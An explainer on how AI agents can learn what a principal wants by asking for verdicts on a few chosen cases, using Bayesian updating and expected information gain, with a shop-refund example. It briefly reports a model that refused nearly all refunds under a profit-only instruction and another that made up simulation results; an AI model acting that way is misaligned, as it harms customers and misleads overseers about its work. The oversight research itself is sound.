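# Choosing Which Decisions to Show a Principal: Learning Intent from a Few Cases

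## How a few judged cases can reveal what a principal wants

Learning intent from cases means finding out what a principal wants by asking for judgements on particular decisions instead of a longer list of rules. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf AI agents act. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. After the principal gives an instruction, the agents write down the different things it might mean, then ask the principal to judge a few decisions where the right choice depends on which meaning is correct. Each answer rules out some of the meanings or makes them less likely. The method builds on work in statistics and machine learning, going back at least to the 1950s, on how to pick the most informative question when each one takes a lot of time, effort or money to answer.

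An instruction is usually a sentence or two long, but agents working under it may make thousands of decisions a week, more than anyone can read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that oversight depends on a reviewer keeping up with the pace and volume of an agent's decisions and understanding them. More agents make both harder. A single busy agent can cause this problem, but the problem matters most in an agent hierarchy, where agents direct other agents and the principal sits at the top. Elaborate hierarchies were still rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues found coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks, and customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to a specialist, but no companies deliberately connecting agents across several business functions.

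People who oversee agents already ration their attention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so this is weak evidence about people in general. But the developers used the tools heavily and understood them well, so a shop owner is unlikely to do better.

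Writing a better instruction helps only up to a point. People rarely spell out everything a task needs, so prompts to agents often allow several plausible interpretations, as *ACCORD* (2026) observes. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) separates "task-valid" results, which meet the stated constraints, from "user-valid" results, which also suit the person who asked. In its example, a teacher's agent returned a price that was correct on the stated terms but wrong for the teacher's needs. A more capable agent would not remove this gap, because only the teacher knows the missing facts. Participants in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) struggled to state their preferences and noticed the agent's implicit decisions only after it had carried them out. When they did review its steps, they were often unsure what to look at, which is a good reason for the agents, rather than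 the principal, to pick the cases.

### A shop owner's refunds

The owner of an online shop might hand refunds over to agents with one instruction, "be generous with refunds but don't be exploited". One agent would sort the incoming requests and pass them to others, which would approve or refuse them. Companies already sell similar software. Amazon Web Services has added agents that process refunds to its customer-service product, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

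The owner's sentence at least mentions both sides of the trade-off. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which AI models each ran a vending machine for a year with a single instruction, to maximise the final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 won with $8,017 by taking the instruction very literally. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a related test by the company Andon Labs, the later Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs. An instruction that makes profit the only target can be read as allowing a model to refuse nearly every refund.

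"Generous but not exploited" excludes that extreme and leaves a lot open. Suppose that three things can make a request doubtful:

- it arrives after the 30-day return window;
- the customer says the item came damaged but sends no photo;
- the customer has already had three refunds this year.

The owner may or may not be willing to overlook each of these, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies. A policy approves a request if it allows everything doubtful about that request, and otherwise refuses it. The table shows which of four requests each policy approves.

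| | Overlooks | A: nothing doubtful | B: late | C: late, no photo | D: late, no photo, fourth refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | lateness | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | missing photo | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | frequent refunds | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | lateness, missing photo | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
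| 6 | lateness, frequent refunds | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | missing photo, frequent refunds | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 8 | all three | approve | approve | approve | approve |

Each of the four requests is a case, meaning a concrete decision, real or invented, that the agents ask the principal to judge. The principal's answer is the verdict. Here the verdict is approve or refuse, but it could also be a choice between two options, such as a full refund or store credit. Each row is a reading, meaning a hypothesis about what the principal wants that is precise enough to predict the verdict on every case. "Be generous" is not a reading, because it doesn't predict a verdict on B, C or D.

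### The question loop

The agents go through six steps.

1. List the readings. The agents take the instruction, plus whatever else they know about the principal, and produce a set of readings with a starting probability for each. For the shop, that is eight readings at 1/8 each.
2. Gather cases. They take past requests, and sometimes invent new ones, and produce the pool, which is the stock of cases from which they choose the next question. An invented case is a synthesised case.
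3. Score the cases. A selection rule takes the pool and the current probabilities and gives each case a number for how useful its verdict would be.
4. Show one. The case with the best score goes to the owner, and a verdict comes back.
5. Update. The verdict and the old probabilities go in, and new probabilities come out.
6. Stop or repeat. The agents look at the new probabilities and at how many more questions the owner will put up with. They either return to step 3 or settle on a reading, which then goes down the hierarchy as the working policy.

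*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the same cycle for machine learning in general. A program picks items from an unlabelled pool, a person labels them, and the program learns from the labels before picking again.

Step 3 has to be repeated after each decision, because one decision can make other cases uninformative. Suppose the owner refuses case B, the late request. That leaves readings 1, 3, 4 and 7. The owner would also refuse C and D under all four, so showing the owner either case would no longer help tell the readings apart.

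### What a verdict is worth

The probabilities before a verdict are the prior, and those after it are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. For a reading $r$ and a verdict $v$,

$$P(r \mid v) = \frac{P(v \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(v \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

where $P(v \mid r)$ is the chance of getting that verdict if $r$ is what the owner wants. If the owner never slips, this chance is 1 for readings that predicted the verdict and 0 for the others. So when the owner approves case B, readings 2, 5, 6 and 8 each go from 1/8 to 1/4, and the other four go to zero. The survivors make up the version space: the readings consistent with every verdict so far.

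Real owners sometimes make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the four readings that predicted the approval each end up with a probability of 0.225, and the other four with 0.025 each. No reading is ruled out, so a later verdict could make an unlikely one plausible again.

Entropy puts a number on how much uncertainty remains. For probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

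measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. Eight equally likely readings have three bits. After a reliable verdict on case B there are two bits left; with the owner who errs one time in ten, there are about 2.47. The drop from prior to posterior is what *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines as the information gain.

The owner would approve case A under all eight readings, so the agents know the verdict before they ask and still have three bits of uncertainty afterwards. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* makes the general point that each case splits the set of hypotheses in two, and that the learner can infer the answer without asking when all the surviving hypotheses agree on it. Case B splits the eight readings into four and four, so either answer removes half. For case D, there is a one-in-eight chance that the owner approves, which leaves a single reading.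 Otherwise the owner refuses, and seven readings remain, with 2.81 bits of uncertainty. On average, D removes less uncertainty than B.

Three cases are enough here. The agents show B, then a prompt request with no photo from a first-time claimant, then a prompt request with a photo from someone on a fourth refund. Each case halves the number of readings left, whatever the earlier answers were. Sixteen readings would take one more case, as long as each case kept halving them.

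Picking requests at random would do much worse, since most refund requests are presumably like A. If nine in ten are clear-cut, the agents will learn something from only one in ten random cases on average. Settles compares the two approaches on sorting online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, a program that chose the posts with the least certain predictions reached 81% accuracy, while one given random posts reached 73%. That task is easy and has only two distinct categories, so the gap may not be the same size for refunds.

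Picking the case that splits the readings evenly doesn't always produce a useful question. An answer can be hard to predict because the readings disagree, or because the owner has no settled view and might say anything. Only disagreement between the readings makes the question useful. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calls for questions where the model is uncertain and the human can give a clear answer.

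### Error, confidence and readings that do not fit

The agents do not always need to find the right row, as long as the error rate is low. The error rate is the chance that the learned reading and the owner would disagree on a request drawn at random from those the shop receives. Suppose the owner wants reading 8 and the agents settle on reading 5. The two differ only over customers with frequent refunds. If those customers send 4% of requests, the error rate is 4%, or 80 wrong refusals in a month with 2,000 requests. In a shop with hardly any such customers, the same mistake would cause very few wrong refusals.

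By chance, the cases in the pool may not resemble the requests that arrive later. A guarantee therefore needs a second number, the confidence, which is how often the procedure would meet its error target over many runs. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) uses these two parameters, which come from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, to require that, with high probability, the learned answer differs only a little from the true one. An owner might ask for an error rate below 2% with 95% confidence. The number of verdicts needed to meet both targets is the query complexity. For the eight readings and an owner who never errs, three verdicts bring the error to zero with certainty, provided the pool contains the right three cases.

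It also depends on the right reading being on the list. A problem is realizable if some reading fits every verdict the principal would give. In the agnostic setting there may be no such reading, and the agents can at best find the one on their list with the lowest error rate. Suppose an owner overlooks lateness for a cheap mug but not for an expensive coat, and no row of the table matches this. If the agents ask about a late mug and then a late coat, the version space is empty and they know that something is wrong. If they ask only about the mug, they confidently settle on a reading that overlooks lateness and wrongly refund every late coat.

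*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) makes the same point about any system that has a user choose from a closed set. Choosing is easy, but the set has to contain the answer because the user cannot supply a missing one. A tired owner who approves on Monday what they refused on Friday produces the same symptom from a different cause. Both problems affect how far to trust the theory's stronger guarantees. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, observes that most existing guarantees for this kind of learning rely on restrictive low-noise assumptions, and tries to avoid them by letting the learner abstain, for a penalty, when it is unsure.

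### Where the idea comes from

The earliest work behind this approach comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics about choosing which experiment to run. In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed the criterion that fits this problem most directly, though *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* notes that good methods for designing experiments already existed. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes his criterion as choosing the experiment with the largest expected fall in entropy from prior to posterior, which statisticians now call the expected information gain. For the shop, the experiment is a case and its outcome is a verdict.

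In computer science, Angluin studied learners that identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. The simplest question is a membership query, which asks whether a particular item is in the set. In one example, the unknown set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first beats the second, so a membership query asks whether one particular hand beats another. An owner judging a refund request is answering a membership query about the set of requests that deserve approval.

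A learner in that framework can invent any item, but people cannot always judge what it invents. Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which people had to label handwritten characters that the learner had made up. Many were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. Active learning, the branch of machine learning that Settles surveys, therefore mostly draws its questions from real data. The learner either considers items as they arrive or, following Lewis and Gale in 1994, chooses them from a pool.

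Preference elicitation uses these tools to find out what a person wants, often by asking them to choose between two options. Researchers now train language models to ask the questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from a highly detailed image caption, deletes some of the details, and rewards an assistant for recovering them by questioning a simulated user who may run out of patience. The researchers can score the result exactly because they have the full caption, and they follow the simulations with a study of real users. No such caption exists for what the shop owner wants, so the agents have to write the candidates themselves.

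## Writing down the possible readings and collecting the cases

A selection rule needs a set of readings and a pool of cases, and it can achieve less if either is poor. The eight refund policies came from listing three doubtful features and taking every combination, but most instructions can't be broken down into separate features so neatly.

### What form a reading takes

A reading can be a set of weights on features, a written rule, or a position in a space that a program has learned from many people's choices.

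With weights, the agents describe each case $x$ by a list of features $\phi(x)$, and a reading is a list of numbers $\theta$, one per feature. The chance of an approval is

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the owner chooses between two options, the input to $\sigma$ is instead the difference between the options' scores, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025), a recent example, estimates unknown weights on known features from a user's choices.

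Weights handle trade-offs well. Suppose every request starts at +3 and loses 2 points for each doubtful thing. A late request then scores 1, which means a 73% chance of approval, and a late request with no photo scores −1, which means 27%. None of the eight policies can express "one doubtful thing is fine, two are not". But a weight shifts the score in the same direction in every case. An owner might be more generous over expensive items with regular customers and less generous with strangers. No single weight on price can capture that, so someone has to add a feature for the combination of price and customer type.

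Written rules can easily include exceptions, such as "refund late returns if the courier was slow" or "never refund worn swimwear". Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, represent a user's intent as sentences that a language model proposes. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a system in which a language model questions the user about concrete scenarios and then writes the rules. The weakness of written rules is that they can be vague. "Be lenient with regulars" predicts nothing until a language model turns it into verdicts, and the model can get those verdicts wrong.

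Readings are also hard to count because the same rule can be worded in many ways. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant working out what code a user wants. Many different programs do the same thing, so uncertainty about the program's text is a poor measure of uncertainty about what the user wants. The paper suggests measuring uncertainty about the code's output instead. For refunds, this means treating two rules as the same reading if they give the same verdicts.

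A learned space also uses weights, but a program finds the features. *LoRe* (2025) learns a shared set of scoring functions from many users' comparisons, then fits a new user's personal weights from only a few examples. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) works similarly. A learned space saves questions if the principal resembles the people in the data, and it can pick up differences nobody has a word for, but it can't express a wish that those people's choices never revealed. The learned features also have no names, so an owner can't read them and object, though *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tries to make them interpretable by separating what users share from where they differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that existing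 methods place each user at a single point with no measure of uncertainty. Without that measure, a selection rule can't score questions by how much uncertainty they remove.

Written rules probably suit the shop owner best. Few shops have refund verdicts from hundreds of other owners, and the owner can correct a rule written in plain English.

### How BED-LLM builds its set

BED-LLM is a method for choosing a language model's questions by expected information gain. Choudhury and colleagues tested it on the game 20 Questions and on finding out what films people like. For films, each hypothesis was a paragraph describing someone's taste, which is similar to a written refund rule. The method rebuilds its set of hypotheses before each question.

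1. Ask the language model for a whole list of hypotheses at once, with a prompt that calls for variety and includes the answers so far. The target was 15 hypotheses for 20 Questions and five for films.
2. Check each hypothesis against every earlier answer. The model estimates how probable the answer would be if the hypothesis were true, and the method rejects the hypothesis if any estimate falls below 0.2.
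3. Keep hypotheses from the previous round that also fit the newest answer.
4. Remove duplicates, and generate more if there are too few, up to three rounds in all.
5. Give every survivor the same probability.

A simpler approach, called in-context updating, is to give the model the conversation and ask for its current guesses. Choudhury and colleagues distrust this because models are overconfident and propose hypotheses that contradict the history. When the researchers drew 200 guesses about a famous person after two questions, most were from a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh. GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after it was told that the person was male. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew, and removing the filter cut GPT-4o's success rate on animals from 93% to 25%.

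However, the filter can remove the right reading. If the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, a reading that predicted the opposite verdict gives the actual one a probability of 0.1, which is below the threshold. One wrong answer therefore removes the right reading, and it can't come back, because new candidates also have to fit the whole history. Bayes' rule would have kept it at a low probability. Agents that copy this procedure should set the threshold below the owner's likely error rate.

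Equal weights cause a smaller problem. If five of 15 candidates are rewordings of "refund late returns", that idea starts with a third of the probability just because the model generated it five times. Comparing the candidates' verdicts across the pool would reveal the rewordings. Instead of using equal weights, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model score how consistent each intent is with the conversation.

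Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) conclude in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that newer models may no longer need BED-LLM's restrictions. They compared language models' updates with exact Bayesian ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models they tested updated badly, which reduced final success by at least 30%. With reasoning, the best of them matched the exact calculation on a task with eight invented classes of protein. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code, and then it matched the exact answer too.

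They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities, and another of their results shows why a hierarchy needs one. When they asked a model for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted one another, with violation rates above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, one model was inconsistent in only one of 30 scenarios. Agents in a hierarchy are, in effect, separate conversations, so they should all read from one table of readings and probabilities, which a few lines of code can update after each verdict.

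### Collecting cases from a hierarchy

The pool should contain decisions from every level. The refund agents log individual approvals and refusals, but the sorting agent also makes decisions that can settle many requests at once, such as sending everyone with three refunds to a stricter queue. Asking agents to pass on only the decisions they found difficult isn't enough, because a refund agent with orders to refuse late requests won't flag those refusals, even if the owner would strongly object to them.

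The next step is to merge near-duplicates. One common way is to have a model convert each case into numbers that represent its meaning, then group cases whose numbers are close. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, sorted a pool of news articles into 15 groups like this. Each group should keep a count of the decisions it stands for. A month of 2,000 refund requests might come down to eight groups:

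| What is doubtful | Requests in the month |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1,800 |
| late | 70 |
| no photo | 40 |
| fourth refund | 50 |
| late, no photo | 10 |
| late, fourth refund | 12 |
| no photo, fourth refund | 13 |
| all three | 5 |

By these counts, agents that refuse all late requests make 70 wrong refusals a month if the owner overlooks lateness and nothing else. If the owner overlooks everything, they wrongly refuse all 97 late requests.

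Merging can also hide a difference that matters to the owner. A late mug and a late coat go in the same group because none of the eight readings mentions price. The agents should keep the original requests and show the owner one of them, including the item and its price.

Low-level decisions usually need rewriting before the owner can judge them. A log entry such as "window exceeded 4d, evidence null, route to deny" means little to a lamp seller. The same facts can be put as a question the owner knows how to answer: "A customer returned a $40 lamp 34 days after delivery. She says it arrived broken but has no photo. Would you refund her?" The rewrite should leave out what the agent decided, since this could sway the answer.

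Some doubts shouldn't reach the owner. A rough test is whether the agent that wrote the instruction can answer without guessing what the owner wants. Suppose the sorting agent has told the refund agents to refuse late returns, and one of them isn't sure whether "late" refers to the day the customer posted the parcel or the day it arrived. If the sorting agent meant the posting date, it can say so. If it never considered the difference and would have to guess, the question is about the owner's intent and belongs in the pool.

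An instruction that is clear but wrong is a harder problem. If the agents generate readings from the sorting agent's instruction, every reading will include refusing late returns, and the agents will never ask whether that is right. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing conversations in which an assistant has misunderstood its user, likewise says that some candidate intents must contradict the assistant's recorded interpretations. The agents should therefore generate readings from the owner's own words, "be generous with refunds but don't be exploited", and include some that conflict with the sorting agent's interpretation.

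### Logged and synthesised cases

Logged cases are realistic by definition, and their counts show how often each kind comes up. Their coverage is worse, because some kinds are rare. Requests with all three problems turn up only five times a month in the table, and a new shop may have none. The log also reflects past policy. If the agents have been refusing late returns since January, some customers will have stopped asking.

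Real requests also tend to differ in several ways at once. If the only late request in the log also lacks a photo and comes from a rude customer, the agents can't tell from a refusal which of these the owner minded. A synthesised case can change one thing at a time. For example, the agents can take a real request and change only the return date, keeping the same lamp and customer. Starting from a real request avoids most of the risk of inventing something nobody can judge, as happened with the hybrid characters in Baum and Lang's experiment. The owner may still fill in a missing detail, for example by assuming that the customer is a regular.

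Sometimes it helps to show a pair of options. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens, on the grounds that comparing takes less effort than rating and brings out preferences people struggle to put into words. An owner who can't say how generous is too generous may still find it easy to choose between a full refund and store credit for a particular lamp.

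A sensible default is to use logged cases when the log has a clean example and to edit a logged case when it doesn't. The owner should know which cases are invented, so that nobody tries to look up the customer.

### Free-form questions

Instead of showing cases, an agent could ask the owner, "How do you feel about late returns?" Two studies, both using GPT-4, compared this kind of question with concrete cases.

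Li and colleagues introduced Generative Active Task Elicitation, in which a language model interviews a person and then predicts that person's judgements. They ran it with 388 participants on three topics: which news articles someone would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses look valid. Each participant spent five minutes answering open-ended questions, answering yes-or-no questions, judging cases the model generated, or using an older method such as writing their own instructions. Open-ended questions did at least as well as the older methods on all three topics, though the advantage was statistically significant only for articles and email addresses. Participants generally found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing instructions.

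That is only weak evidence against choosing cases carefully. The study tested active learning only on articles, and its method cycled through the 15 groups without calculating which article would be most informative. For email addresses, invented cases were the only kind of question that did significantly better than asking nothing.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added the calculation to this idea a year after the interview study first circulated as a preprint in 2023 (it was published in 2025). In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, and a Bayesian model tracks the weight the reader gives each feature. The system chooses the pair of options with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 puts the comparison into plain language with two sample articles. About 40 people tried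 each version and then made 15 choices between real *New York Times* articles.

OPEN beat the versions that relied on GPT-4 alone. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, but comparisons combined with explicit weights worked better still. People who saw raw feature lists instead of plain-language questions did significantly worse, which supports rewriting low-level refund decisions in plain language. Participants' own rankings of the features were a poor guide to their later choices, and an owner's account of what matters may be just as unreliable.

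OPEN's main limitation is its fixed list of ten features. If GPT-4 leaves out the one that matters, no comparison will include it. BED-LLM later dropped the list and still improved film recommendations over plain prompting, though the users in its tests were simulated.

Later work also shows how much free-form questioning depends on the model. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) asked 11 open-weight models which pieces of information were worth pursuing for a given purpose. The correlations between models mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, so two shops with the same instruction but different models could get quite different interviews. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

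Open-ended questions can bring up things that a list of cases would miss. De Lima and Yang give the example of a recruiter who unexpectedly learns that a candidate worked at NASA, which no checklist would have turned up. For refunds, it makes sense to begin with a question or two like "Which refund do you most regret giving?", add any new readings the answers suggest, and then use cases to choose between the readings.

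### When the right reading is missing

Suppose the earlier owner, who overlooks lateness for a cheap mug but not for an expensive coat, treats missing photos and frequent refunds the same way. No policy on the list makes this distinction by price. The agents ask about six cheap items: two late, two without a photo and two from customers on a fourth refund. The owner approves them all. With a one-in-ten error rate, the policy that overlooks everything now has a probability of 96%, even though it would refund every late coat.

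Nothing about those six verdicts looks wrong. If the agents then ask about a late coat and the owner refuses, the refusal is probably a slip under Bayes' rule, and the probability of the wrong policy falls only to 88%.

Some missing readings are worse, because the agents never ask the question that would expose the mistake. As with case A, all eight policies approve any request with nothing doubtful about it, so asking about one has an expected information gain of zero. If the owner never refunds worn swimwear, the agents won't find out, because those requests are among the 1,800 that look settled. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove a version of this for a simple two-experiment problem. In that problem, an experimenter who always picks the experiment that is most informative about the current model will never run the one that shows the model is wrong.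 *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) adds that under a wrong model, questions that look highly informative may yield much less information than expected.

The clearest sign that the list of readings is incomplete is a verdict that was unlikely under all of them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to a robot arm. A person kept pushing the arm closer to the table, but the robot had no hypothesis about distance from the table. The method estimates both what the person wants and how closely the person seems to follow any of the robot's hypotheses. If none of them fits well, a hypothesis is probably missing.

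Ma and colleagues turn the warning into a test of whether the set contains the right reading. Someone writes down a rival explanation before seeing the verdicts. The test then divides the probability of the verdicts under the rival by their probability under the existing reading that fits them best. If the right reading is in the set, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

Suppose the rival is "overlook anything on cheap items, nothing on expensive ones". The owner approves a late mug, refuses a late coat, approves a mug with no photo and refuses a coat with no photo. The rival predicts all four decisions correctly, so their probability under it is $0.9^4$. The best of the eight policies predicts two of them wrongly, so their probability under that policy is $0.9^2 \times 0.1^2$. The ratio is 81, and the agents should conclude that their set is missing something.

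That depends on knowing how often the owner makes mistakes. If the agents allow for any error rate, random answers could also explain the verdicts, and the ratio drops to about 10. Adding one more mug and one more coat, both from customers on a fourth refund, raises it to 34. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with robots, which can mistake a missing hypothesis for noise and need more input to tell the difference when their hypotheses are more flexible.

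In tests on simulated physical systems, Ma and colleagues gave their method 200 problems whose true mechanism it could not express. It detected this in 88% of them and wrongly settled on an answer in 5.5%. The method could run up to 32 experiments per problem, which is more verdicts than many owners would give, and owners, unlike physical systems, get tired.

Several cheaper signs are worth watching for:

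- The owner gives the same surprising verdict when the case comes up again a week later. A slip would probably have gone the other way the second time.
- The surprises have something in common that no reading mentions, such as expensive items.
- The language model can't find enough readings that fit the history, even after several attempts.
- The owner says "it depends" or asks for a fact that isn't in the case. BED-LLM's film questions always included a "none of the above" option, and a refund question should have one too, with room for a reason.

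If the agents only ask about cases on which their readings disagree, though, they will miss gaps like the worn swimwear, where every reading makes the same mistake. They should therefore also use a few of the owner's verdicts on randomly chosen requests that seem settled.

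## Choosing cases by uncertainty and expected information gain

Apart from those random checks, the agents aim to ask about the cases whose verdicts will help them most, which they have to estimate before they know the verdicts. The simplest approach is to ask about the cases whose verdicts they find hardest to predict.

### Uncertainty sampling

Agents that use uncertainty sampling show the owner the case whose verdict they can predict least well. To predict a verdict $v$ on a case $x$, they average the readings' predictions, giving more weight to the likelier readings:

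$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(v \mid r, x)$$

With the eight refund policies, case B (the late request) has a 50% chance of approval, and case D (the request with all three problems) has a 12.5% chance.

There are three common ways to score how unpredictable a verdict is:

- Least confidence picks the case whose most likely verdict has the lowest probability.
- Margin picks the case with the smallest gap between the two most likely verdicts.
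- Entropy picks the case whose verdict probabilities have the highest entropy.

If the owner can only approve or refuse, least confidence, margin and entropy all pick the case whose probability of approval is closest to 50%. They can disagree when there is a third option, such as store credit. Suppose the agents assign 50% each to a full refund and store credit for a late mug. For a late coat, they assign 40% to a full refund, 30% to store credit and 30% to a refusal. Margin picks the mug because its top two verdicts are tied. Least confidence and entropy pick the coat, which has an entropy of 1.57 bits, compared with 1 bit for the mug.

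None of these scores depends on why a verdict is hard to predict. In a new case, E, a customer says her parcel never arrived, the courier says it did, and there is no other evidence. Suppose the owner has no settled view on such requests and might answer either way, whatever they think of lateness, missing photos and frequent refunds. Every reading gives approval a 50% chance, so case E has an entropy of one bit, the same as case B, but the owner's answer would not be evidence for or against any reading.

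The problem gets worse as the agents learn. Each useful verdict makes other cases easier to predict, while the uncertainty about E stays at one bit. After three well-chosen verdicts, only one policy is left, and E is the most uncertain case in the pool. Uncertainty sampling would then keep sending lost-parcel cases to an owner who can't decide about them.

### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of a case is the average fall in entropy over the readings that its verdict will bring:

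$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[P(r)] - \sum_v P(v \mid x)\, H[P(r \mid v, x)]$$

The first term is the agents' current uncertainty about which reading is right. The second is the uncertainty they expect to have after the verdict, weighting each possible verdict by its probability. For case D, the second term is 1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the gain is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

A second formula always gives the same number:

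$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[P(v \mid x)] - \sum_r P(r)\, H[P(v \mid r, x)]$$

The first term is the entropy score from uncertainty sampling. The second is how unpredictable the verdict would still be, on average, if the agents already knew the right reading. That remaining unpredictability comes from the owner's slips and unsettled views, so a verdict can't reduce it.

The formulas agree because the total uncertainty about the reading and the verdict doesn't depend on which one the agents learn first. The entropy of the reading plus the entropy left in the verdict once the reading is known equals the entropy of the verdict plus the entropy left in the reading once the verdict is known. Rearranging this equation turns one formula into the other. The second formula is usually easier to use because there may be hundreds of readings but only two verdicts.

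The table shows the calculation for four cases, first for an owner who never errs and then for one who answers wrongly one time in ten. All figures are in bits.

| Case | Verdict entropy | Leftover | Gain | Verdict entropy, 10% errors | Leftover, 10% errors | Gain, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing doubtful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| B: late (4 to 4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
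| D: all three problems (1 to 7) | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| E: lost parcel (coin flip) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish B from E, and it ranks E above D even though E has no expected information gain. When the owner makes mistakes, D's expected information gain falls by more than half, because an approval would no longer be strong evidence for the policy that overlooks everything. The agents would expect an approval 20% of the time, and nearly half of those approvals would be mistakes.

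The zero for E is correct only if the owner has no settled view on lost parcels. If the owner always refunds them but no reading includes that rule, E still scores zero, which is the same problem as with the worn swimwear.

### Scoring with a language model's probabilities

Both formulas need $P(v \mid r, x)$, the chance of each verdict if a given reading is right. The agents can look this up in a table for the eight policies, but they need a language model to estimate it for a reading such as "refund late returns if the courier was slow". BED-LLM estimates this chance as follows.

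1. The language model proposes candidate questions, 15 at a time in 20 Questions and eight for films. In 20 Questions, the prompt asks for questions that split the current hypotheses into roughly equal groups.
2. For every pair of a hypothesis and a question, the program reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, assuming the hypothesis is true.
3. It averages these probabilities over the hypotheses and takes the entropy of the result.
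4. It also takes the entropy under each hypothesis separately, averages those, and subtracts the average from the figure in step 3.
5. The question with the highest result goes to the user.

Suppose five written refund rules give one case approval chances of 90%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, and another case 70%, 60%, 60%, 50% and 50%. Both average 58%, so both have a verdict entropy of 0.98 bits. The average entropy left once the rule is known is 0.57 bits for the first case and 0.96 for the second, so the expected information gains are 0.41 and 0.02. Choudhury and colleagues show the same contrast with two questions about an unknown famous person. Asking whether the person is European and asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal have similar answer entropies, 0.97 and 0.89. But the first question has a gain of 0.80 and the second only 0.01, because knowing who someone is rarely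 reveals which kind of metal they prefer.

BED-LLM's questions are all multiple choice, so that the program can list every answer and add up the probabilities. The model estimates these probabilities without the earlier conversation, and including it lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one game the researchers examined, ten hypotheses were enough to rank five questions in the same order as 85 did.

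The refund agents need only 64 estimates, one for each combination of the eight readings and eight kinds of request. They can reuse these estimates for every later question, because only the probabilities of the readings change.

### What the experiments found

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 20 Questions, with 100 hidden targets each for animals, celebrities and things. A second language model was given the target and answered the questions. BED-LLM's success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than with direct prompting, in which the model simply came up with the next question itself. With GPT-4o, for example, success on celebrities rose from 45% to 86%.

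Some of that improvement comes from better hypotheses rather than the selection rule. A fairer test of the rule keeps everything else the same and replaces the expected information gain with the entropy of the answer. This lowered the success rate by an average of 13 points across the 18 combinations of model and category. It also saved no time, because both measures use the same estimates. Calculating the gain explicitly also helped a lot compared with leaving the choice to the model. When GPT-4o was given the same candidate questions and asked to choose the most informative one, it found only 50% of the celebrities.

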